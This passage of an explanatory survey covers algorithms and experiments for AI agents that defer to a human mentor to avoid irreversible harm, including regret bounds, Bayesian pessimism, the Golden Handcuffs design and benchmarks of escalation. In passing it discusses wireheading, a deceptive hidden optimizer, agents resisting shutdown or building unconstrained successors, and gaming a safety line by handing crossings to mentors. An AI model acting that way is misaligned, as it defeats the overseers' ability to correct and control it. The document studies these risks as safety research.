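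Suppose, for example, that the overseers who can label about 10,000 of a million requests spend that many queries at random under the later version, with the same class and L, and set the threshold to 0.001. The agent then makes at most 100 errors in expectation, and each adds at most 0.1% to the risk, for a total of at most 10%. If one feature between 0 and 1 describes each request, unfamiliar inputs add at most about 3,000 queries. Halving the threshold would halve the added risk and raise that query limit to about 6,000. With ten features, it would multiply the limit by 1,024.

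An agent set up for a longer run is safer, but only because the mentor answers more questions. With one feature, the later version makes about 32,000 random queries in a million rounds, with an added risk of at most 3.2%. In a billion rounds, the limit on added risk falls to 0.56%, but the number of random queries rises to 5.6 million, even though the mentor makes a smaller share of the decisions.

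Computation is another obstacle. The Hedge version has to keep a weight for every policy on its list, and the list may need about 10⁸⁴ policies when the Littlestone dimension is 10 and there are a billion rounds.

### Cut-offs become learnable

The binary search that defeats ordinary learners on cut-off rules does very little harm to an agent with a mentor and local generalization, because each step brings the scores closer together and confusing nearly equal scores is almost harmless.

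Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for inputs with a single feature, which works even if an adversary picks every score. It divides the scores into g equal buckets, asks the mentor the first time a score falls in a bucket, and repeats that answer for later scores in the same bucket. Only the bucket that contains the cut-off can lead to errors, and the loss from each is at most L/g. To stop an adversary from exploiting that bucket indefinitely, the algorithm splits any bucket in half after T/g uses and asks again in the new halves when it needs to.

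For cut-off rules, the regret is at most 4LT/g², and the number of queries is at most 5g if the scores lie between 0 and 1. With L = 1, a billion requests (T) and a million buckets (g), the agent asks the mentor about at most 5 million requests, or 0.5% of them, and adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. This is the most encouraging of these results at a realistic scale, but it depends on a single score that captures everything relevant to the danger.

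### Environments with traps

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely the only goal. A surgical robot could avoid injuring anyone by never moving, but then it would be useless. The 2025 paper therefore extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions affect its later situation. In each round, the agent takes an action in its current state, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and determines the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be traps, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent.

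Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Plaut and colleagues say that earlier work with a mentor achieved sublinear regret only for a finite number of states. With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about each one, but in practice it may never see exactly the same situation twice.

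Their proof is a chain of three reductions. The first adds random querying to an ordinary online learner, and the second adds the familiarity test. The third shows that the resulting agent also earns a high reward, without any change to the algorithm. It splits the regret into two parts by asking what the mentor would have earned in the states the agent reached:

- The agent may take worse actions than the mentor would in those states. Each error costs at most 1 in immediate reward, so this part is no larger than the number of errors.
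- The agent may reach worse states than the mentor does. This part includes the traps.

We can bound the second part by picking any set of states for each round and treating the probability of landing in it next as if it were a chance of survival. Local generalization must then hold for these probabilities, meaning that borrowing the mentor's action from a similar state changes them only slightly. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the catastrophe guarantee holds for every permissible payoff function at once, including this artificial one. Therefore, if R is the bound on the added risk, the agent's one-step shortfalls in reaching the chosen sets add up to at most R over the whole run.

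The mentor's chance of being in any given set of states therefore exceeds the agent's by at most R. For the set of all states outside a trap, this means the agent is at most R more likely than the mentor to be in the trap. So worse states reduce the agent's expected reward by at most R per round, or TR over T rounds. The goal had to be subconstant because, with a constant R, TR would grow linearly in T and the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

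The final regret is of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ), and the number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + the expected value of Dⁿ). For the earlier class with one feature and a billion rounds, the agent's errors reduce immediate reward by at most 178. The full regret bound is 5.6 million out of a possible billion, and almost all of it comes from the chance of ending up in worse states. With ten features, the bound is 390 million.

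Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. With 100 features, the rate in the bounds on both regret and queries would still be 90% of T after a billion rounds. They suggest starting the agent with a set of existing examples, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole range of situations by asking. The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes the state and knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. It guarantees that the agent's performance will approach the mentor's, but not that it will exceed it.

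### When there is no mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has no mentor to ask. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. In each round it either commits, which means following that policy, or abstains for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input is more unfamiliar the farther it is from a fixed point, the origin. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

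The agent learns only from the rewards it receives when it commits, because abstaining doesn't reveal what would have happened. One theorem shows that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. This result applies to many standard algorithms, because they begin by trying every action once.

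Caution does not help if all the inputs are far from anything familiar. Suppose every input is at distance T, with T = 1,000 and L = 1. In one world committing always earns 1, and in the other it always loses 999. An agent that never commits forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first world, while an agent that commits once loses 999 in the second. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent cannot know beforehand which world it is in.

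Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only where the agent could recover from an error. It always abstains on inputs further than ln T from the origin. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show with high confidence that committing there is harmful, after which it always abstains in that cube. For a billion rounds and L = 1, the region has a radius of about 21, so the agent loses at most about 21 in expectation from one commitment. This loss is large, but the agent can recover from it over a billion rounds.

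The regret is at most of order

(L + s²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where s measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of experimenting, and the second is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining on remote inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms are sublinear. If the probability of a distance beyond r falls like 1/r, the agent abstains on about 5% of a billion inputs because they are too far away.

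The logarithms matter a great deal over a billion rounds. With one feature, T^(2/3) × (ln T)² is about 430 million. With two features, T^(3/4) × (ln T)³ is about 50 billion, which is worse than always abstaining, since an agent that always abstains can forgo at most a billion. The algorithm has to test about 41,000 intervals with one feature and up to 43 million squares with two.

An agent with a mentor can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it. The agent here has no mentor, so it must commit repeatedly in a harmful cube to learn this, and it needs more attempts when the rewards are noisy or the harm is slight. It must also know L and the noise level beforehand. The guarantee requires inputs drawn independently from one distribution, so it does not cover an adversary or a population that drifts. Abstaining must also be safe, which it may not be for a car in fast traffic or a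 surgical robot halfway through an operation.

Liaw and Plaut also point out that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a given horizon. A loss of a million cancels everything an agent could earn in a million rounds, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a billion. A real trap keeps reducing the reward for as long as the run lasts, and their guarantee does not cover environments with such traps.

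## Bayesian agents that hand uncertain actions to a human

When inputs have many features, few inputs are similar to each other, so the agent of Plaut and colleagues may have to ask about nearly everything. A Bayesian agent does not need a measure of similarity. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world in a set of possible worlds, and revises these probabilities into a posterior as it makes observations. It can act in a state that nobody has seen before if the action is acceptable in every world that remains plausible.

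### Delegative reinforcement learning

As far as Kosoy knew, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* was the first work to prove a regret bound for an agent that asks for help in an environment with traps. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, has to meet two conditions:

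- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every state, the mentor has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The second condition is weak. With ε = 0.1, the mentor may choose badly almost nine times in ten, as long as the bad choices do no permanent damage. Kosoy therefore measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the mentor's, and an agent that always asked the mentor could do very badly by that standard.

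The first condition lets the agent avoid traps without knowing where they are. Any action that the mentor might take is safe, so the agent only has to predict what the mentor might do. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every hypothesis the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. Follow the policy that would be optimal if it were correct.
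3. Before each action, check every surviving hypothesis. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, take it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, let the mentor act instead.
4. Update the probabilities after seeing the mentor's action, if there was one, and the new state.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the one drawn in step 2, take any action that passes the check in step 3 until the interval ends, or ask the mentor if no action passes.

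Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers wants to delete an old archive. Under nine of its ten hypotheses, the mentor sometimes deletes archives of this kind. Under the tenth, the mentor never does, because they contain the only copy of some customer records. The agent has to ask the mentor as long as it has not ruled out the tenth hypothesis. It can do so at once if the mentor deletes the archive, but the hypothesis becomes more probable if the mentor keeps choosing something else.

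Without step 5, a far-fetched hypothesis could block a useful action for a very long time. But step 5 may also make the agent discard the correct hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), averaged over which of them is correct.

The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. When the agent asks about an action in step 3, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η give the mentor zero probability of taking it, while others, also with a combined probability of at least η, give a probability above ε. The mentor's choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by an average of order ηε. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so it makes at most on the order of ln N/(ηε) queries. This limit depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

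Rewards lose value by a factor γ per step, which gives the agent an effective horizon of T = 1/(1 − γ). Regret is on a scale from 0 to 1. With suitable settings, it is less than

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (b + 1) / T)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, b measures how costly a recoverable error can be, and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The probability of more than K queries is at most this same quantity plus

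(C/K) × (N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ × T)^(1/4).

With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1, and b and C both set to 1, the regret bound falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 6 × 10¹¹ steps. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a week would need about 1.2 million years to reach that horizon. The bound on the mentor's workload is much more favorable. With a probability of at least 80%, the agent asks the mentor fewer than 4 million times over that horizon, or less than once in 150,000 steps on average.

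Halving the regret takes 16 times as many steps, and going from 10 hypotheses to 100 takes two million times as many. These numbers are so large partly because the bound has to hold whichever hypothesis is correct. If the overseers only need an average regret of 0.1 over the ten hypotheses, about 60 million steps are enough with the same constants.

The list of hypotheses has to include the truth about both the mentor and the environment. If all ten hypotheses wrongly give the mentor some chance of deleting the archive, the agent deletes it without asking. The condition on traps also allows no exceptions, so a human who deletes the wrong archive once in ten thousand times does not meet it. The overseers cannot fix this by adding such slips to the hypotheses, because the check in step 3 tests only whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is zero. If every hypothesis gave the mentor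 a tiny chance of taking every action, the agent would never need to ask.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

A finite list of world-models is a severe restriction. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that can have infinitely many, for example every world whose behaviour a computer program could simulate. They argue that it is safe to assume that a set this large contains the true world. But with so many models, they cannot ensure that anyone could calculate the posterior in practice.

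At each step, the agent takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these worlds. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It hands control to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

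Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero. They don't give a rate of convergence for either result.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have not happened before, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. Nobody has to define the event or tell the agent about it. For every world-model, the set also includes a version that is identical until the last backup is deleted and gives zero reward from then on. The two versions make the same predictions until the deletion, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the disastrous version of the true world among those it considers. Deleting the last backup then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

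The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the disastrous version of the true world. If that prior probability is one in a million and the overseers want a failure probability of at most 1%, β must be at least 99.999999%. With β this high, the agent takes an enormous number of strange worlds into account. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could start by acting alone for a while, which would eliminate many wrong models and make the true world and its disastrous version more probable.

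The theorem allows the agent to behave differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is, and so earns more than the mentor. An outside observer will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

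This is consistent with the theorem. Becoming 99% certain is an unprecedented event, so when β is close to 1, the flip that brings the observer to 99% is almost certainly one of the mentor's own. The agent can bring a situation close to a limit that the mentor alone would rarely have reached, and an ordinary action by the mentor can then cross it.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally, that pessimism could prevent wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. Taking over the keyboard would bring high reward under a plausible world-model in which the reward is whatever someone types there, but low reward under another in which it is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might experiment to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward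 from the takeover.

### Imitation that asks when models disagree

An agent that imitates the mentor needs no reward signal. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove results for an imitator in an environment that never resets. The imitator needs no model of the environment, but its prior must include the mentor's true policy.

The imitator considers every model of the mentor whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. Suppose one model of a reviewer approves a request with probability 90% and another with probability 60%. The imitator approves with probability 60% and refuses with probability 10%, the lower of 10% and 40%. It asks the reviewer with the remaining 30% probability.

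Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes/no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. There are 531,441 possible models of the travel agent. A client leaves if the evidence that the recommendations do not match their tastes exceeds 100 to 1. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator deferred to the travel agent an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

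The theorem is far weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities to

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is the prior probability of the mentor's true policy. In the simulation α was 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models start with equal probability, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, because there are only that many steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

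Safety depends on the true policy remaining among the models that the imitator considers, which has a probability of at least 1 − α/w. While it remains, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the mentor would be to take that action. Including the actions the mentor chooses when asked, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the mentor, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ never exceeds 1% over 1,000 steps, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor has at most about a 1 in 48,000 chance under the imitator. Because θ may not always stay small, the paper's general theorem gives a much looser bound.

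Alignment researchers have debated whether this also limits the harm from a hidden optimizer. One of the imitator's models might have a goal of its own, predict the mentor accurately for years, and then give a harmful action a high probability at a critical moment. Such a model cannot make the imitator more likely to take the harmful action, because the true model gives that action a low probability and the imitator uses the lowest. The deceptive model can only create a disagreement, which makes the imitator query the mentor, and the mentor's answer is then evidence against the deceptive model.

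The objection to this approach is that it may require too many queries. Suppose the shortest program that describes the mentor is 100 bits longer than the shortest deceptive one. In a prior that favours short programs, the true policy may start with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller still, the query bound exceeds 2⁴⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, which quickly raises the true policy's probability if most wrong models make different predictions early on. But a deceptive model would make the right predictions during that period. They describe a similar worst case, in which many models each differ from the truth at only one step, and that step is different for each model.

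They also acknowledge that no computational model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that if the closest available model rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a chance to do better than its mentor, but the imitator does not, because it only copies.

### Golden Handcuffs

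*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to an agent that maximizes reward, but makes it pessimistic in a simpler way. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds in which the reward can fall to −L, a large negative number. After a long period of good rewards, the agent believes that a new scheme could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal. The title refers to the pay packages that companies use to keep employees from leaving.

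The prior covers every world that a computer program could generate, and each additional bit in a world's shortest description halves its weight. Such a prior is called universal, and AIXI is the standard name for an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under it. Ebtekar and Cohen add one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or AI systems. At step t, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a longer turn, the agent does the following:

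1. Calculate the highest value it can expect, where the value is a discounted average of future rewards. If this is −1 or less, let a mentor take the step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), pick a mentor at random and let that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest expected value.

With L = 999, the first rule always applies if the agent sees at least a 0.2% chance that the reward is about to fall to −999 forever, because the value is then at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

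Without the second rule, such a cautious agent might never discover good strategies that the mentors know. The rule makes the agent rely heavily on the mentors at first. With γ = 0.99, mentors take about 70% of the actions around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as the best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3+ε) of the first T steps, for any ε above 0. For a billion steps, T^(2/3) is a million, or 0.1% of them, but this leaves out the constants, which can be large. The explicit bound is on the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls. With a single mentor, its main term is 4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) × T^(2/3), where w is now the prior weight of the true world. If L is 999 and the true world takes 100 bits to describe, the bound rules nothing out until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps.

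The first rule applies on at most L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) steps in expectation. In the same example, this bound is about 7 million, however long the run lasts.

### Why a mentor goes first

The safety theorem covers any event that a short enough program can recognise from the agent's history and its latest action. Let K be the length of that program in bits. If L is at least 2^(K+c), where c is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. The proof develops the idea of the disastrous version of a world:

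1. For every world in the prior, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and then pays −L for ever.
2. Describing the twin takes only about K more bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of at most about 2^K.
3. Before the event, both make the same predictions, so the twin keeps its share of the posterior.
4. If the event happens, the twins together are probable enough to bring the agent's expected value down to −1 or less.
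5. The agent acts by itself only if some action has an expected value above −1, and it picks the best one. It therefore does not pick an action that causes the event.

Since every world has a twin, the required L does not depend on how complicated the true world is, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's bound. The safety theorem also holds for every possible history, even if the prior does not contain the true world, but the performance result requires the prior to contain it.

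The required L doubles with every bit of K. A 100-bit program, about as long as 12 characters of text, needs an L of more than 10³⁰. Each time L doubles, the number of steps before the performance bound rules anything out grows about 64-fold. The overseers therefore cannot protect against complicated events without giving up any useful performance guarantee.

### Replies to the objections

The ideal agent cannot be computed because no program can evaluate the universal prior exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen note that Cohen and Hutter's approach can limit the prior to worlds and events that a program can evaluate quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They also cite recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate the universal prior. If so, developers might be able to build the handcuffs with existing machine-learning methods.

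It is unclear whether the safety theorem would still hold under such an approximation. The agent's caution comes entirely from improbable worlds in which some new event leads to disaster. A network could predict ordinary data extremely well without giving those worlds close to the right weight. A version of the objection that the prior must contain the truth would then apply, because the prior would have to contain the right disasters.

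The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. If no mentor can achieve some superhuman result, then under the theorem the agent may be unable to achieve it either. Even reaching the millionth step is a simple event that has never happened before. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

Gradual harm is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent runs a factory and raises its emissions by 0.1% a day. The mentors have sometimes done the same, so no single increase is new. The theorem still gives some protection, because a short program can recognise the first time emissions pass twice their original level. If L is large enough, the agent will not be the first to pass that level. A larger L extends this protection to repeated events. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause such an event until mentors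 have caused it 36 times.

However, the agent can raise emissions to just below the line and then hand over to a mentor, who crosses it with another routine increase. After enough crossings, the event is no longer novel. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing the bad event, and say that researchers need to study how feasible this is when each mentor inherits the consequences of others' actions. The theorem also does not protect against harm that leaves no trace in the agent's observations, unless a short program can recognise the actions that lead to it.

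Another concern is that the agent might try to stop the mentors from taking over. It plans as if it would never hand over control, so in its calculations it gains nothing by resisting. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent may still learn that people switch it off after someone presses the button, and try to stop them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own design to be more robust because the agent hands over control when its expectations fall, and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

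The paper has no solution for an agent that builds a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out only if a short program could recognise, from the agent's history, the action that creates the successor.

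## Experiments on when agents ask for help

The theorems about mentors are useful to overseers only if the agent notices that a situation is unfamiliar before it acts. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses a similarity test for this, and the Bayesian agents check whether their hypotheses disagree. Ordinary neural networks have neither check built in, so experimenters have used signals that are easier to compute, such as how uncertain a network is about its next action. They first tried these signals on agents that play video games, and more recent studies examine language models.

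### The moved coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

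*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. The "weak" agent had trained with the coin at the end. An "expert" agent, which had trained on levels with moved coins, stood in for the mentor. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, each generated from its own random seed. At any time step, it could ask the expert to choose its next action. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, with no penalty for asking for help. The researchers compared methods at the same ask-for-help percentage, which is the share of time steps in which the agent asks.

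Five detectors used the weak agent's action probabilities or the raw scores behind them. One, for example, requested help when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on the original levels, choosing one that triggered requests in, say, 20% of time steps. On the levels with moved coins, the same threshold again triggered requests in close to 20% of steps. By this measure, the agent was about as confident in the changed game as in the original, which suggests that these detectors are poor at recognizing unfamiliar situations.

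With every detector, the agent did better when it asked for help than when it didn't, even if it asked very rarely. But it asked late, most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended as usual. It rarely asked when it came to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and treats distance from the centre as a sign of novelty. It did slightly better than the action-based detectors when it used the raw image, and clearly better when it used the weak agent's internal features. However, an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, also beat all five action-based detectors and roughly matched Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect this was because many of the random requests came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent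 to the coin.

Asking for help at random works better when a game offers many chances to correct the agent's course. If a level had a single fatal step, an agent that asked at random 10% of the time would face that step without help 90% of the time.

To see how much better a detector could be, the researchers trained two policies for requesting help directly on the levels with moved coins, which overseers could not normally do. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the weak agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all, since the agent could succeed in training without detecting it,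 and that a detector built on those features cannot register that the coin has moved. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the behaviour of a policy trained on the features.

For the theory, this experiment mainly tests the distance measure. A moved coin changes only a few pixels and perhaps none of the agent's features, so a similarity test based on either could easily classify the level as familiar. The experiment leaves out much of what the theorems cover. The weak agent did not learn from the expert's answers, no adversary chose the levels, and missing a coin lost the agent only that one game. Overseers who can predict what will change may not need a detector if they can vary it in training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to ignore the coin if it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

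### YRC-Bench

A single game could be unrepresentative, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, introduced YRC-Bench, a set of 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, a novice that has mastered one version of the task must handle a harder or different version with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts.

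Developers of a coordination policy cannot use the expert or the test tasks, so they need another way to set its thresholds. Danesh and colleagues propose simulating the problem on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

Each step the expert takes lowers the score. At the largest deduction per step, a novice that always hands over control earns about zero, and the final score combines results at several deduction sizes. The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Detectors based on the novice's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although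 Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. A detector that works well on one task may therefore not work well on another.

To estimate the best possible rule, the researchers trained coordination policies on the test tasks with the expert present. On all five robot tasks, even the worst of these policies beat every practical method. Its score was 13.7% higher for packing boxes and at least 40.3% higher for stacking blocks into a pyramid.

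Better thresholds would not have closed most of these gaps. Choosing among the existing candidate policies by their true test performance barely improved the results in most environments, but replacing the candidates with policies trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19. A rule that compares one number with a threshold seems too simple for many of these tasks. In 15 environments, including the raw observations worked better than relying on the novice's internal signals alone, which agrees with the finding about the missing coin.

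Of these environments, LavaGap, a maze in which falling into lava is fatal, comes closest to irreversible harm. Some detectors almost matched the best possible rule there. Danesh and colleagues think this is because the lava separates moves the novice is sure about from moves it is not. But the training maze also contained lava, and the test maze was only larger, so the novice could learn about the danger by dying in training. Overseers cannot learn about a real catastrophe that way. The benchmark also restarts after every episode, uses simulated experts with a fixed penalty for consulting them, and includes no adversary who looks for cases the detector misses.

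### When language models escalate

Overseers can tell a language model in words how serious an error would be. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether eight models take this into account. Each model made yes/no predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

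If a human's time costs c and a wrong action costs w, a model that is right with probability p should ask for help when c is less than (1 − p)w, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c/w. When an error costs four times as much as a human review, the model should ask for help if it is less than 75% likely to be right. If it overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points, it will act alone on cases where it is only 55% likely to be right, at an expected cost 1.8 times that of a review.

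The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, so that they could separate the model's threshold from its confidence. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold would be optimal if one error were as bad as the number of human reviews shown in the last column.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied price of an error |
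|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite price |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite price |

The thresholds differ by 38 points between the two GPT-5 models and by 25 between the two Qwen models. The larger model is more cautious in the Qwen pair and less cautious in the GPT-5 pair, so a company that upgrades to a larger model from the same family can't predict how its reviewers' workload will change.

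The researchers also estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated when it had no information about accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

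Just telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating hardly helped. When the model could also reason at length first, the share of correct decisions about escalation rose from 62% to 79%. With similar changes, GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to calculate whether to escalate raised its share to almost 100%, including on a type of task it had not trained on. However, the fine-tuned model had learned to do the arithmetic without learning to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. Without the information about accuracy, it invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then made the right choice in about 84% of cases overall, but in only 48% to 68% when an error was four times as bad as escalating.

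This experiment tests the thresholds derived from theories of escalation that weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a review. The conditions are easy because both quantities are known, each decision is separate, and nobody chose the cases to mislead the model. If an error were a million times as bad as a review, the threshold would be 99.9999%, and self-estimates that are off by tens of percentage points would be useless for applying it.

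### Gaps that appear during the work

In longer tasks, an agent may not discover what it doesn't know until it has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A request to count "quick pit stops", for example, might not define "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions that targeted a hidden detail.

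Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given every detail in advance, but 39% when it had to ask for missing details. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86% to 5%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask.

Claude uncovered 61% of the hidden details in the database tasks by asking questions, and GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14%. A task requires all its details, and an agent that notices each gap with an independent probability of 61% would find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The chances multiply as the chances of survival do in the theory of catastrophes. The failures here were only wrong code and wrong queries, though, and the agent could try again.

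Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking relevant questions and finding the hidden details. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. Such training requires tasks whose missing details someone has already identified.

### A fixed number of questions

Overseers may want to cap the number of questions an agent can ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) imposed such caps on eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models handled 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. Without a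 cap, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions per conversation.

| Questions allowed | Average task reward (0–100) | Share of the gain from asking | Attention cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 49% | 73% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 71% | 52% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 80% | 36% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 100% | 0% |

A cap of one to three questions keeps 86% to 94% of the reward, but a model that asks nothing already gets 72%, so a cap of one question loses half of what asking can add. Instructing a model to ask sparingly, without enforcing a limit, reduced the attention its questions required by only 16%.

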